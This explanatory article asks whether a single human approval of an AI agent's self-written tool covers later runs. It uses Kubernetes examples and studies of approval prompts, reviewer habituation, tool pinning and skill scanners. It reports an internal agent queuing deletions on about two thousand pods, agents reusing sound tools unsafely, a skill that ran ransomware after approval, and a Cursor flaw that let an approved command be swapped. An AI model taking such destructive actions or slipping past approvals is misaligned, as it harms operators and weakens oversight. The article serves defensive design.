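# Does one human approval cover an AI agent's repeated use of a tool it wrote?

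## What does a person approve when an agent writes a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by running other programs, called tools. KodeKloud, which trains software engineers, describes an agent as "a language model wired to a set of tools, running in a loop." A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. Each request to run a tool is a tool call.

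Some agents also write tools. When no existing tool fits the task, the agent writes a new program or procedure and saves it in a store called a skill library so it can use it again. Tools can delete data and stop services, so developers often make the software pause until a person agrees. Here, an approval is a person's recorded agreement to something an agent proposes to do or to keep.

The scope of an approval is the set of later actions that it covers. When a person approves a single action, the approval ends once the action is done. The scope is harder to determine when a person approves a stored tool, because the tool remains after the task is finished. It may run again next month, for a colleague, on machines that have since changed, and somebody has to decide whether the original approval still applies.

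### Pods, labels and selectors

Kubernetes is a good test case because agents already write and keep tools for it, and one short command there can affect a handful of programs or several hundred. It is open-source software for running applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Workloads*, part of the official documentation, defines a pod as a set of one or more running containers. A container is a program packaged with what it needs to run. People seldom manage pods one by one. They state how many they want, and a background program called a controller keeps that number running. If somebody deletes one of these pods, the controller starts a replacement.

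Some pods have no controller to replace them. An engineer can start one by hand for a single job, such as converting a database to a new format, and set it never to restart. If the job crashes, the pod stays on the cluster with the status Failed, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, and deleting it also destroys any storage tied to that pod's lifetime. Another common status, CrashLoopBackOff, means a container keeps crashing and Kubernetes is waiting before it restarts it. Neither status is enough to tell whether deletion is harmless, because that depends on whether a controller will replace the pod and on what the pod was holding.

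Labels are tags, such as `environment=production`, that people attach to pods and other objects. A selector is a condition on labels, and it matches whatever objects meet the condition at that moment. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* explains that many objects normally carry the same label and that users can add or change labels at any time. In one of its examples, a single command adds the label `tier=fe` to all three of a web server's pods. Any selector for `tier=fe` then matches three more pods, although nobody has edited the selector.

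Namespaces divide a cluster into separate areas and, according to Kubernetes' *Namespaces*, suit clusters with many users spread across teams or projects. A service account is the identity under which a program acts on the cluster. Administrators attach permissions to it much as they would to a person's login. Cluster state is what is running at a given moment and how it is configured.

### From a request to a stored tool

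*KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a system from the University of Bologna that manages a Kubernetes cluster through requests in ordinary language. A supervising model passes each request to a specialised agent, such as one for logs or one for access rights. If no registered tool can do the job, the request goes to a code generator, which works in five stages.

1. Generate. A language model writes a Python function from the request, with error handling and a fixed output format.
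2. Test. The software runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and looks for syntax errors, missing libraries, crashes and use of restricted system functions.
3. Evaluate. The software examines the output: whether it has the expected structure, whether it answers the request, and whether the code did anything prohibited, such as opening files without authorisation.
4. Write metadata. The model produces a name, a specification of the inputs and a readable description.
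5. Register. The software appends the function to a permanent file and adds it to the global list of tools.

Registration makes the tool "immediately available to other agents and future workflows." The system marks the tool as machine-written so administrators can audit or remove it.

The two researchers tested KubeIntellect on a live cluster of 170 pods with 200 different requests. No existing tool matched 77 of the requests, so these went to the code generator, which registered 63 new tools and failed on the other 14 after three retries. The researchers report a 93% success rate in tool creation, but 63 out of 77 is 82%. The 93% matches 186 out of all 200 requests, which counts as successes the 123 requests for which the system never tried to create a tool.

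Evaluation took three thousandths of a second on average, compared with more than eight seconds for writing the code. That is enough time for little beyond mechanical checks on the output and too short for a person to read anything, so any human judgement has to come from the approval prompts. In the trial, 118 agent responses led to a request for clarification or to an approval checkpoint, some of them connected with creating or registering tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini do not count the two separately, so the number of approvals is unknown. They also do not state what an approval at registration covers afterwards.

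KubeIntellect's documentation is more specific about when approval happens, though somewhat inconsistent. In its guide to human approval, the workflow pauses before the code generator starts, when there is no code to review. The user sees a request to generate new code or tools, with the note "This will create new functionality in your system," and can approve or deny it. Typing "ok" is enough to approve. The prompt doesn't mention later runs, other users or other clusters. An unanswered request expires after an hour, but the guide gives no expiry date for a tool generated after approval.

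A sample session in KubeIntellect's *AI-Powered Kubernetes Debugging & Management* shows a different prompt: "Review generated code before registration?" The user can read the code before answering. If the user says yes, the system keeps the tool for reuse across sessions and gives it a SHA-256 checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. This user has therefore approved a particular piece of code, while the user who answered the earlier prompt approved an attempt to write something. Both said yes, and neither prompt mentioned using the tool again later.

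KubeIntellect's documentation suggests that approving a tool at registration covers only keeping the tool. The guide describes a separate confirmation, naming the resource and namespace, before the deletion agent removes anything, and the debugging page describes an approval before every write operation. But the guide's confirmation applies only to the deletion agent, and neither document covers the case in which another agent calls a generated function whose code deletes pods.

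A more recent system does not require a person to approve each tool. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs faults on Kubernetes. After a repair, the agent writes a playbook of instructions and scripts for recognising and fixing that kind of fault. The playbook uses placeholders instead of service names so that it can be reused on other services with the same problem. The agent also writes a detector, a small program that watches the cluster and points to the playbook when the fault returns. It then commits both to the application's code repository, where an automatic check rejects a detector that does not compile or that refers to a missing playbook. People can read and edit the playbooks and detectors, but the paper describes no step at which a person must approve a playbook before the agent uses it. The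 closest equivalent to approval is the human operator's initial description of what a healthy application looks like.

Agents keep such procedures to make repairs faster. On 30 test incidents that repeated known faults with different details, stored playbooks cut the median repair time by 52%, from 584 seconds to 282. They did not raise the success rate, which was 60% with them and 63% without. A person who took five minutes to answer an approval prompt would use up almost all of the time saved. Li and colleagues instead have the agent confirm, before it acts, that the condition the playbook assumes is present on the live cluster. In a second set of 30 incidents, all with unfamiliar faults, detectors suggested an irrelevant playbook in 9 cases, and the agent discarded all 9 suggestions. The agent checks whether the repair fits the fault, but not whether anyone has agreed to it.

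### Ana's clean-up tool

In an invented example, an engineer named Ana looks after a test cluster. On Monday some pods keep crashing and hold up a test run, so she asks her agent to clear them. The agent has no suitable tool, so it writes one, `clear_failed_pods(selector)`, which deletes every pod that matches the selector and is either marked Failed or stuck in a crash loop. The agent proposes to run it with the selector `tier=backend` and to keep it in the skill library. Ana reads the code and approves.

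The tool deletes four pods. All four have a controller, which starts replacements, and the test run goes ahead. The effect of a run is what it changes in the world, as distinct from the command that causes the change. On Monday, the effect of the deletion command was little more than four restarts.

Later the tool comes up again in four situations, each of which departs from Monday in one respect.

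- **The edited tool.** The agent has rewritten the function so that it also deletes pods that have waited more than ten minutes to start. The name is still `clear_failed_pods`.
- **The sixty pods.** Ana's agent runs Monday's exact code with Monday's selector on the same test cluster. Another project has since put the label `tier=backend` on its own pods, and many of them are failing. The tool would now delete sixty pods. Some are one-off jobs that nothing will recreate, and their temporary storage would go with them.
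- **Ben's run.** Ben works in another team. His agent finds the tool in the shared library and runs it on the test cluster, where it would again delete four pods that a controller replaces.
- **The production run.** An agent calls the tool on the cluster that serves customers, to silence an alert about crashing pods. Ana wanted to unblock a test. Here the colleagues who have to find out why the pods crashed may lose their evidence.

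Ana's approval is stale in the case of the sixty pods because the command, though unchanged, no longer has the effect she approved. In Ben's run, by contrast, the effect is the same and only the person is new.

### Three models of approval

Under per-use approval, the software asks a person before every run of the tool. Current Kubernetes agents mostly work this way for risky actions. In kagent, another agent framework, the developer lists the tools that require approval, and the project's tutorial includes the destructive ones. KubeIntellect has also moved toward per-use approval. Its home page, *AI DevOps Engineer for Kubernetes*, labels the earlier version "legacy," and KubeIntellect's *Architecture* lists three fixed tools and no code generator. A person must now approve each medium- or high-risk command separately.

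Under per-artifact approval, a person approves the tool once, and every later run of that same tool is allowed. This is a standing permission, which stays in force without anyone asking for it again. Scoped approval is also a standing permission, but only within stated limits, such as place, caller, size of effect, number of runs or time. Suppose Ana's approval covered only Monday's version of the code, used by her own agent on the test cluster until Friday, with up to ten pods per run, all of them with a controller. A run outside any of these limits would be a re-approval trigger, an event that ends an approval and requires a person to decide again.

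| Later use | Per-use approval | Per-artifact approval | Scoped approval, with Ana's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited tool | Asks | Runs if the system identifies tools by name; asks if it compares checksums | Asks: new version |
| The sixty pods | Asks | Runs | Asks: too many pods, and some have no controller |
| Ben's run | Asks, most likely Ben | Runs | Asks: different caller |
| The production run | Asks | Runs | Asks: different cluster |

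Per-use approval sends all four cases to a person, but the result depends on what that person sees. The current KubeIntellect prompt shows a risk level, the command and any accompanying configuration text. If the command contains a selector, the prompt for sixty pods could look the same as the prompt for four, so Ana could object again but would have no new reason to. People also make mistakes when they answer many prompts in a row, which is a separate problem. In Ben's case, the software would presumably ask Ben, who is at the keyboard, and Ana's approval would play no part.

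Per-artifact approval lets through at least three of the four, because their code is identical to the code in Monday's run and inspecting it can't tell them apart from that run. Whether the edited tool also gets through depends on what counts as the same tool. A checksum settles that only if the system compares it with the approved checksum before each run.

The scoped column looks better than it should, because anyone who already knows the four cases can write limits that catch them. On Monday, Ana does not know them. She might well have written only "test cluster, thirty days", and then the edited tool, the sixty pods and Ben's run would all go ahead. Tighter limits would also stop Ben's run, which would have done no harm. The production run is caught by a limit on where the tool can be used, and software can easily check which cluster a tool is about to act on. It is harder for software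 to check why someone is using the tool. If somebody used it on the test cluster to make an awkward alert go away, the run could meet all of Ana's limits and proceed.

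## Why not ask before every use?

When the agent asks before every use, each approval covers one run, so nobody has to work out whether Ana's agreement on Monday extends to Ben or to the production cluster. The person approving can see the inputs the agent has chosen and, if the prompt is good enough, what is on the cluster at that moment. Ana also doesn't have to guess on Monday which limits will matter later, because a prompt on Thursday can show her that the selector now matches sixty pods, and she can refuse.

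Some experimental evidence supports asking every time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The first group approved or refused every action. The second decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all 7 unrequested ones. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 53.9% in the second and about 40% in the third.

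The third group did badly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them as prompts, and they then approved prompts more often than the other groups did. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan's result favours asking every time over these particular rules, but it is only weak evidence about standing permissions in general, because the participants granted hardly any. Even the most successful group, which had only 18 prompts to answer, let two in five unrequested actions go ahead.

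### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran a larger controlled test of per-use approval. By default, Claude Code used to pause for a person's approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which a separate automatic check examines each tool call and blocks those it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test behind this change.

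Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

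Human testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved. If every tester had worked alongside auto mode, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, and 110 commands would still have got past both.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain that decline, but not why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, or they may not have cared much what happened in somebody else's test environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

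The second possibility is the main reason for caution, because an engineer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial interest in an agent that stops less often. Its article gives no figure for how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment. That figure matters because a reviewer could catch nearly every harmful command by refusing almost all commands.

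The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

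Independent figures for human reviewers are better than Anthropic's, though still poor. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a timed browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Players had good reason to pay attention, since they knew they were looking for threats and about 34% of the commands were threats. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk. They did worst with `npm run analyze`, which runs the project's script named "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script's code, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

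An agent-written tool has the same weakness, because a prompt may show a short, reassuring name like `clear_failed_pods` without showing the code it runs. Anthropic's testers failed to stop commands whose text was plainly dangerous, and the command in the sixty-pod case does not even look dangerous.

Automatic checks can catch some mistakes of this kind. Inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment's 13.6% success rate, unless people check more carefully when they get few prompts and the systems are their own, which the experiment did not test.

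### How users get rid of the prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gave the figure as 93%. Even careful users would approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer who met one dangerous command in a hundred would approve 99% of them. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans leave more room for disagreement, so some of the gap would remain even if users read every prompt. But the figure suggests that users object when an agent asks them about something they have a view on.

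In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were rushed. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, so it isn't reliable evidence of growing trust in the agent.

Many users go further and turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats these rules as practically equivalent, because a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. It is unclear whether the two percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had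 bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Per-use approval can turn into a standing permission that nobody planned. Suppose Ana's agent asks about the clean-up tool every morning, and on the fifth morning she clicks "don't ask again" because she wants to get on with the test run. She has not reread the code, chosen a cluster or set an end date. Depending on how the software matches commands, her click may cover the edited tool, the sixty pods and the production run. A rule that allows Python would be broader still. If her agent writes its tools in Python, the rule would cover every tool it has written or will write, whereas on Monday Ana at least read the code of the tool she approved.

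Wang, Li and Tian (2026) survey approval designs in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. They write that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning the range of things that can run unchecked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, there was a prompt, but it showed the command and not what the command would do to the files. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people seldom write them when nothing has broken.

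Users who turn off approval prompts can still supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking each command and started watching the work as a whole. That kind of supervision requires someone to be present, but a stored tool can run when nobody is watching.

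### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) relies on the theory that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. The closer the match, the less attention they pay. Because the comparison is unconscious, resolving to read every prompt carefully may not prevent habituation.

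Vance and colleagues first looked for the effect in the brain. Fifteen people viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same and appeared four times a day. Another twenty looked different each time, for instance with a red background or an animation. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. People's gaze settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

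In the second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. They also tested the students on the list and warned them that they could lose course credit. At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

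These students knew exactly what to look for and believed their own phones and credit were at stake, so the experiment answers part of the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, whereas coding agents can ask a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, according to Anthropic. However, the experiment took place on phones, not with agents, and Vance and colleagues left out 32 students who dropped out within the first seven days.

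*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

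The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They consider habituation the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, but better code would also need fewer comments. If they are right, the problem extends beyond prompts for single commands. Ana did similar work on Monday when she read a new tool's code, and by her fortieth tool she might read less closely.

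### Would a better prompt help?

A defender of per-use approval can reply that the problem is how the prompts are written. Wang and colleagues find that most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which gives even an attentive person little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better prompt could help.

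One of their scenarios concerns a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps earlier, the agent has copied the raw invoices into a file, and it now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine on its own. Eighty volunteers judged requests of this sort, 12 each, of which 6 were safe and 6 unsafe. Hossain and colleagues divided them among four prompts:

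- With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- When the prompt also showed the exact inputs, they approved 43.3%.
- When it added the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%.
- When it arranged the same facts around the consequence, stating for example that the attachment came from raw invoices, they approved 24.2%.

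Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the interval around the estimate runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the consequence prompt, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, so a hundred consequence prompts would take nearly an hour.

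For the clean-up tool, the software could look up what the selector matches before it shows Ana the approval prompt. The prompt might then read "This will delete 60 pods. Nothing will recreate 15 of them. The last run deleted 4." Per-use approval is meant to let Ana decide based on current facts like these, which the command alone doesn't show.

She would still have to read it. Half the requests in this study were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger where unsafe requests are rare, but they did not test this. The share of bad requests varies widely across the four studies that counted wrong approvals.

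| Study | How often a bad request came up | Bad requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Wauters (game) | About 34% of commands | About 34% |
| Yan (people asked every time) | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues (conventional prompt) | 6 of 12 requests | 55% |
| Anthropic (paid testers) | Once per session | 86% |

Different people answered different questions in these studies, so the table can't show how much of the variation is due to rarity. But the one study in which bad requests were rare has by far the worst result, and it is the closest to Ana's situation. If her agent runs the tool every morning on four or five pods, she may have approved much the same prompt fifty times before the number of pods in it changes to sixty. The software could make the unusual prompt look different, as Vance and colleagues did with their warnings, or ask only when the number is unusual.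 Asking less often would probably do more to hold her attention, but the ordinary runs would then rely on an earlier approval.

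## Is it enough to approve the tool once?

Ana could use the time she spends on prompts to review the tool once, and then let every later run go ahead. Fifty prompts at 16 seconds each, the median for the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, take about 13 minutes. A proper review takes little longer. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two security researchers looked for flaws in 200 published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each.

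A review can also improve the tool. If Ana reads `clear_failed_pods` carefully on Monday, she may notice that it never checks whether a controller will replace a pod, and she can have the agent add that check. This makes every later run safer, including those nobody watches, whereas a prompt about sixty pods on Thursday lets her stop only that run.

Reusing a tool also reduces variation. A language model that gets the same request on two mornings can write two different programs, and Ana would have to check both. A stored function follows the same instructions each time, so a successful test on Monday is some evidence that it will work on Friday.

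If a tool is approved only once, a mistake in that review carries over to every run. Even careful reviewers make mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two researchers initially disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills, mostly because the same code could be either a legitimate function or an attack.

### Name, version or digest

Software that remembers an approval has to recognise the tool when it comes up again. Matching by name is the simplest way, but it is too weak because a tool can change and keep its name. When the agent extended the edited tool to pods that are slow to start, the name stayed the same, so a name check would apply the old approval to the new behaviour. Some of those pods may be healthy, since a pod on a busy cluster can wait more than ten minutes for a free machine.

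This weakness has already caused a security flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent can use tools from other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A configuration file in each project lists the tools and the commands that start them. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and afterwards recognised it only by its name. Anyone who could edit a shared project's file could replace the approved command with a different one, and Cursor would run it without asking. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. Cursor released a fix in July 2025 and now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an extra space.

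The files at a web address can also change after someone approves it. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 published skills whose listings linked to seven abandoned repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. A stranger could have registered the old account names and put different files at the same addresses.

A version number is more specific, but the tool's publisher chooses it, so Ana's agent could rewrite the function without changing the number. Even when the publisher does update it, people can learn little from the new number about what changed. Between versions 0.1.34 and 0.1.35, Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer, added an input for choosing the program that interprets each command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run.

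A cryptographic digest, such as KubeIntellect's checksum, depends on the file's contents, so any edit changes it. If the software compares digests before every run, an edited tool goes back to Ana whatever its name or number. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that an agent can't change a skill it has loaded unless a person agrees. A log records the digests from before and after the change, and the new version must be verified again before the next session.

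### How often would the software ask again?

Pinning, which limits an approval to one exact version of a tool, can bring back many of the prompts that a single approval was meant to remove. MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents, publish a definition of each tool, with a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 of these servers and counted how often four rules would have required a user to approve an existing tool again.

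| Rule | When it asks again | Re-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the definition | The inputs or the description change | 2,004 |
| Pin the inputs | The inputs change | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The inputs may allow something new | 645 |
| Compatibility | An old call would stop working | 617 |

Nobody uses all 39 servers, so no user would see all 2,004 prompts. But 1,895 of them came from 228 updates to popular third-party servers, or about eight per update. Most prompts would be about harmless changes. Among the 580 changes that left old calls working, Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 that gave the agent significant new power, such as choosing where data goes. The compatibility rule produces slightly fewer prompts than SchemaCaps but lets all 76 through, because it checks only whether old calls still work.

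Users may not be asked to approve a tool again when its inputs widen. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that run or scan MCP tools and found none that demonstrably asks for new approval in this case, though they could not determine whether two of them do.

None of the four rules reliably catches Ana's edited tool. The tool takes a selector both before and after the edit, so its inputs are identical, and even the strictest rule in the table would let it run unless the agent also updates the description. In Ameur and colleagues' staged tests, a tool that changed its behaviour but kept the same definition got past every rule. Ana's software can catch the edit by taking a digest of the code, because the code is in her own library. This isn't possible for a tool on somebody else's server, where the user sees only the definition.

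### From Voyager to self-written skills

Early skill libraries had less need for human approval. Voyager, a research agent from 2023, wrote short programs for tasks in the video game Minecraft, so a bad program could do damage only inside the game. It used a language model to judge whether each program had worked and stored the successful ones for later.

In late 2025, Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a format it also released as an open standard. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts and reference files. The agent normally sees only the names and descriptions, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. In Liu and colleagues' collection of 31,132 skills, 88.5% had no scripts. These skills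 are more like the repair playbooks that Li and colleagues' Kubernetes agent writes than like Ana's function.

By 2026, agents were routinely writing such artifacts themselves. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary tools, tests and reusable skills among the things that agents now create, revise, keep and share as they work. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sample of 7,959 skill files, at least 40% had changed since their creation, and over a third of the recorded revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or another automated program. In 55% of the revised skills they compared, the change affected a rule or a procedure. An approval tied to the original file would have lapsed in all these cases, often for good reason.

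Products differ in who checks a skill before it enters the library. According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), the agent Hermes can optionally ask for a person's approval before it writes a skill. Another agent, OpenClaw, automatically validates each skill it writes and keeps old versions so users can undo changes, but nobody has to review a skill before the agent reuses it. Public marketplaces rely mainly on automatic scanners. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out that a new version inherits the trust earned by earlier versions, and that an agent chooses skills by their descriptions and permissions, without seeing the procedure inside.

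### How reliable are the checks?

Liu and colleagues ran an early large-scale survey of flaws in skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. Their software searched each skill for 14 dangerous patterns, and a language model then judged the suspicious cases. They found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills. Allowing for detection errors, they estimated that the true share was between 23% and 30%.

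The headline figure includes both serious problems and careless habits. In 5.2% of skills, the worst pattern strongly suggested malice or created an immediate risk, such as hidden instructions or password theft. Another 8.1% were ambiguous, and 12.8% had only minor faults, such as requesting more permissions than the skill needed. Of the skills with scripts, 40.6% had a flaw, compared with 24.2% of those without.

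Holzbauer and colleagues later studied 238,180 skills, with much more reassuring results. They sampled skills that two scanners had both rated high risk and used a language model to compare each with the project it came from. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A tool that reads passwords, for example, is less alarming when it is part of a well-documented password manager.

Holzbauer and colleagues looked for malicious skills, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted mistakes by well-meaning developers. Ana's agent isn't trying to harm her, so the rate of mistakes matters more to her. But both surveys cover published skills, so their results may not apply well to tools that an agent writes for its own use.

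Scanners also disagree with each other. Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' collection. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. In a test described in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a small language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones.

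False alarms are a particular problem for tools like Ana's. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that a rule-based scanner flagged standard operations commands as attacks, and that at most 1.1% of its alarms were correct. If a scanner flags nearly every tool that manages servers, the person reviewing the alarms will probably stop reading them, as people do with permission prompts. A scanner could still help Ana find lines that deserve a closer look, but a clean result would be weak grounds for permanent approval.

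### What a digest leaves out

Even after a good review, a matching digest shows only that the files it covers haven't changed. Many tools also depend on software outside those files. In a sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues studied more closely, 156 used outside libraries without specifying fixed versions, and 67 downloaded a script and ran it. In both cases, the code that runs can change while the skill's own files stay the same. The sample over-represents rare flaws, so these shares don't apply to skills in general.

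Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. They cite a demonstration from December 2025 in which security researchers built a skill that appeared to make animated images. Once the user had approved it, it could download and run ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay.

Developers can close part of this gap by packaging a tool with its libraries in a container image, the file from which a container starts, and pinning the image's digest. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) does this in an example configuration for running agents' code on Kubernetes. The digest then covers the libraries too, but not anything the tool downloads after it starts.

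Remote services are harder to pin. Suppose Ana's tool asked another team's service which pods were safe to delete. If that team changed how the service answered, her tool could delete different pods without any change to its code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that changes in outside services or data formats can make an unmodified skill misbehave. Alerts after every outside change would produce many false alarms, so *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) suggests monitoring only the assumptions a skill relies on. In a test on known changes, the best version of this method caught 76% of those that mattered and raised no false alarms. An unchanged tool can also have a new effect because the cluster itself has changed.

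A written skill's behaviour also depends on the model that reads it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested a skill for organising notes, to which someone had added an instruction to read a particular index file. They gave the new text to 16 models, five times each, with a request for which the instruction mattered. The models followed the instruction in 43 of the 80 answers, although the text, and therefore its digest, was the same every time. Approving a written skill therefore gives less assurance about what it will do than approving a program does, and switching to a new model can change the skill's behaviour even if its text stays the same.

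Ana's function is ordinary code, so it doesn't vary in this way. But her agent still decides when to call it and with which selector, and neither choice is part of the digest.

### Sound tools, harmful reuse

Experiments with tools that agents write and reuse suggest that these choices matter a great deal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second posed a security risk, such as an archive built to write files outside the folder. A language model then judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

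Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with a range from 56% to 76%. In 34.5% of all cases, the stored tool itself had a flaw, which a careful review might have caught. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Reviewing the tool's code could not have caught these failures, which make up nearly half of the total.

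One of Shao and colleagues' additional examples resembles the production run. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. It later used the tool on medical data, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Someone approving the tool for customer data would have had no reason to object, just as Ana had no reason on Monday to think about lost evidence on the production cluster.

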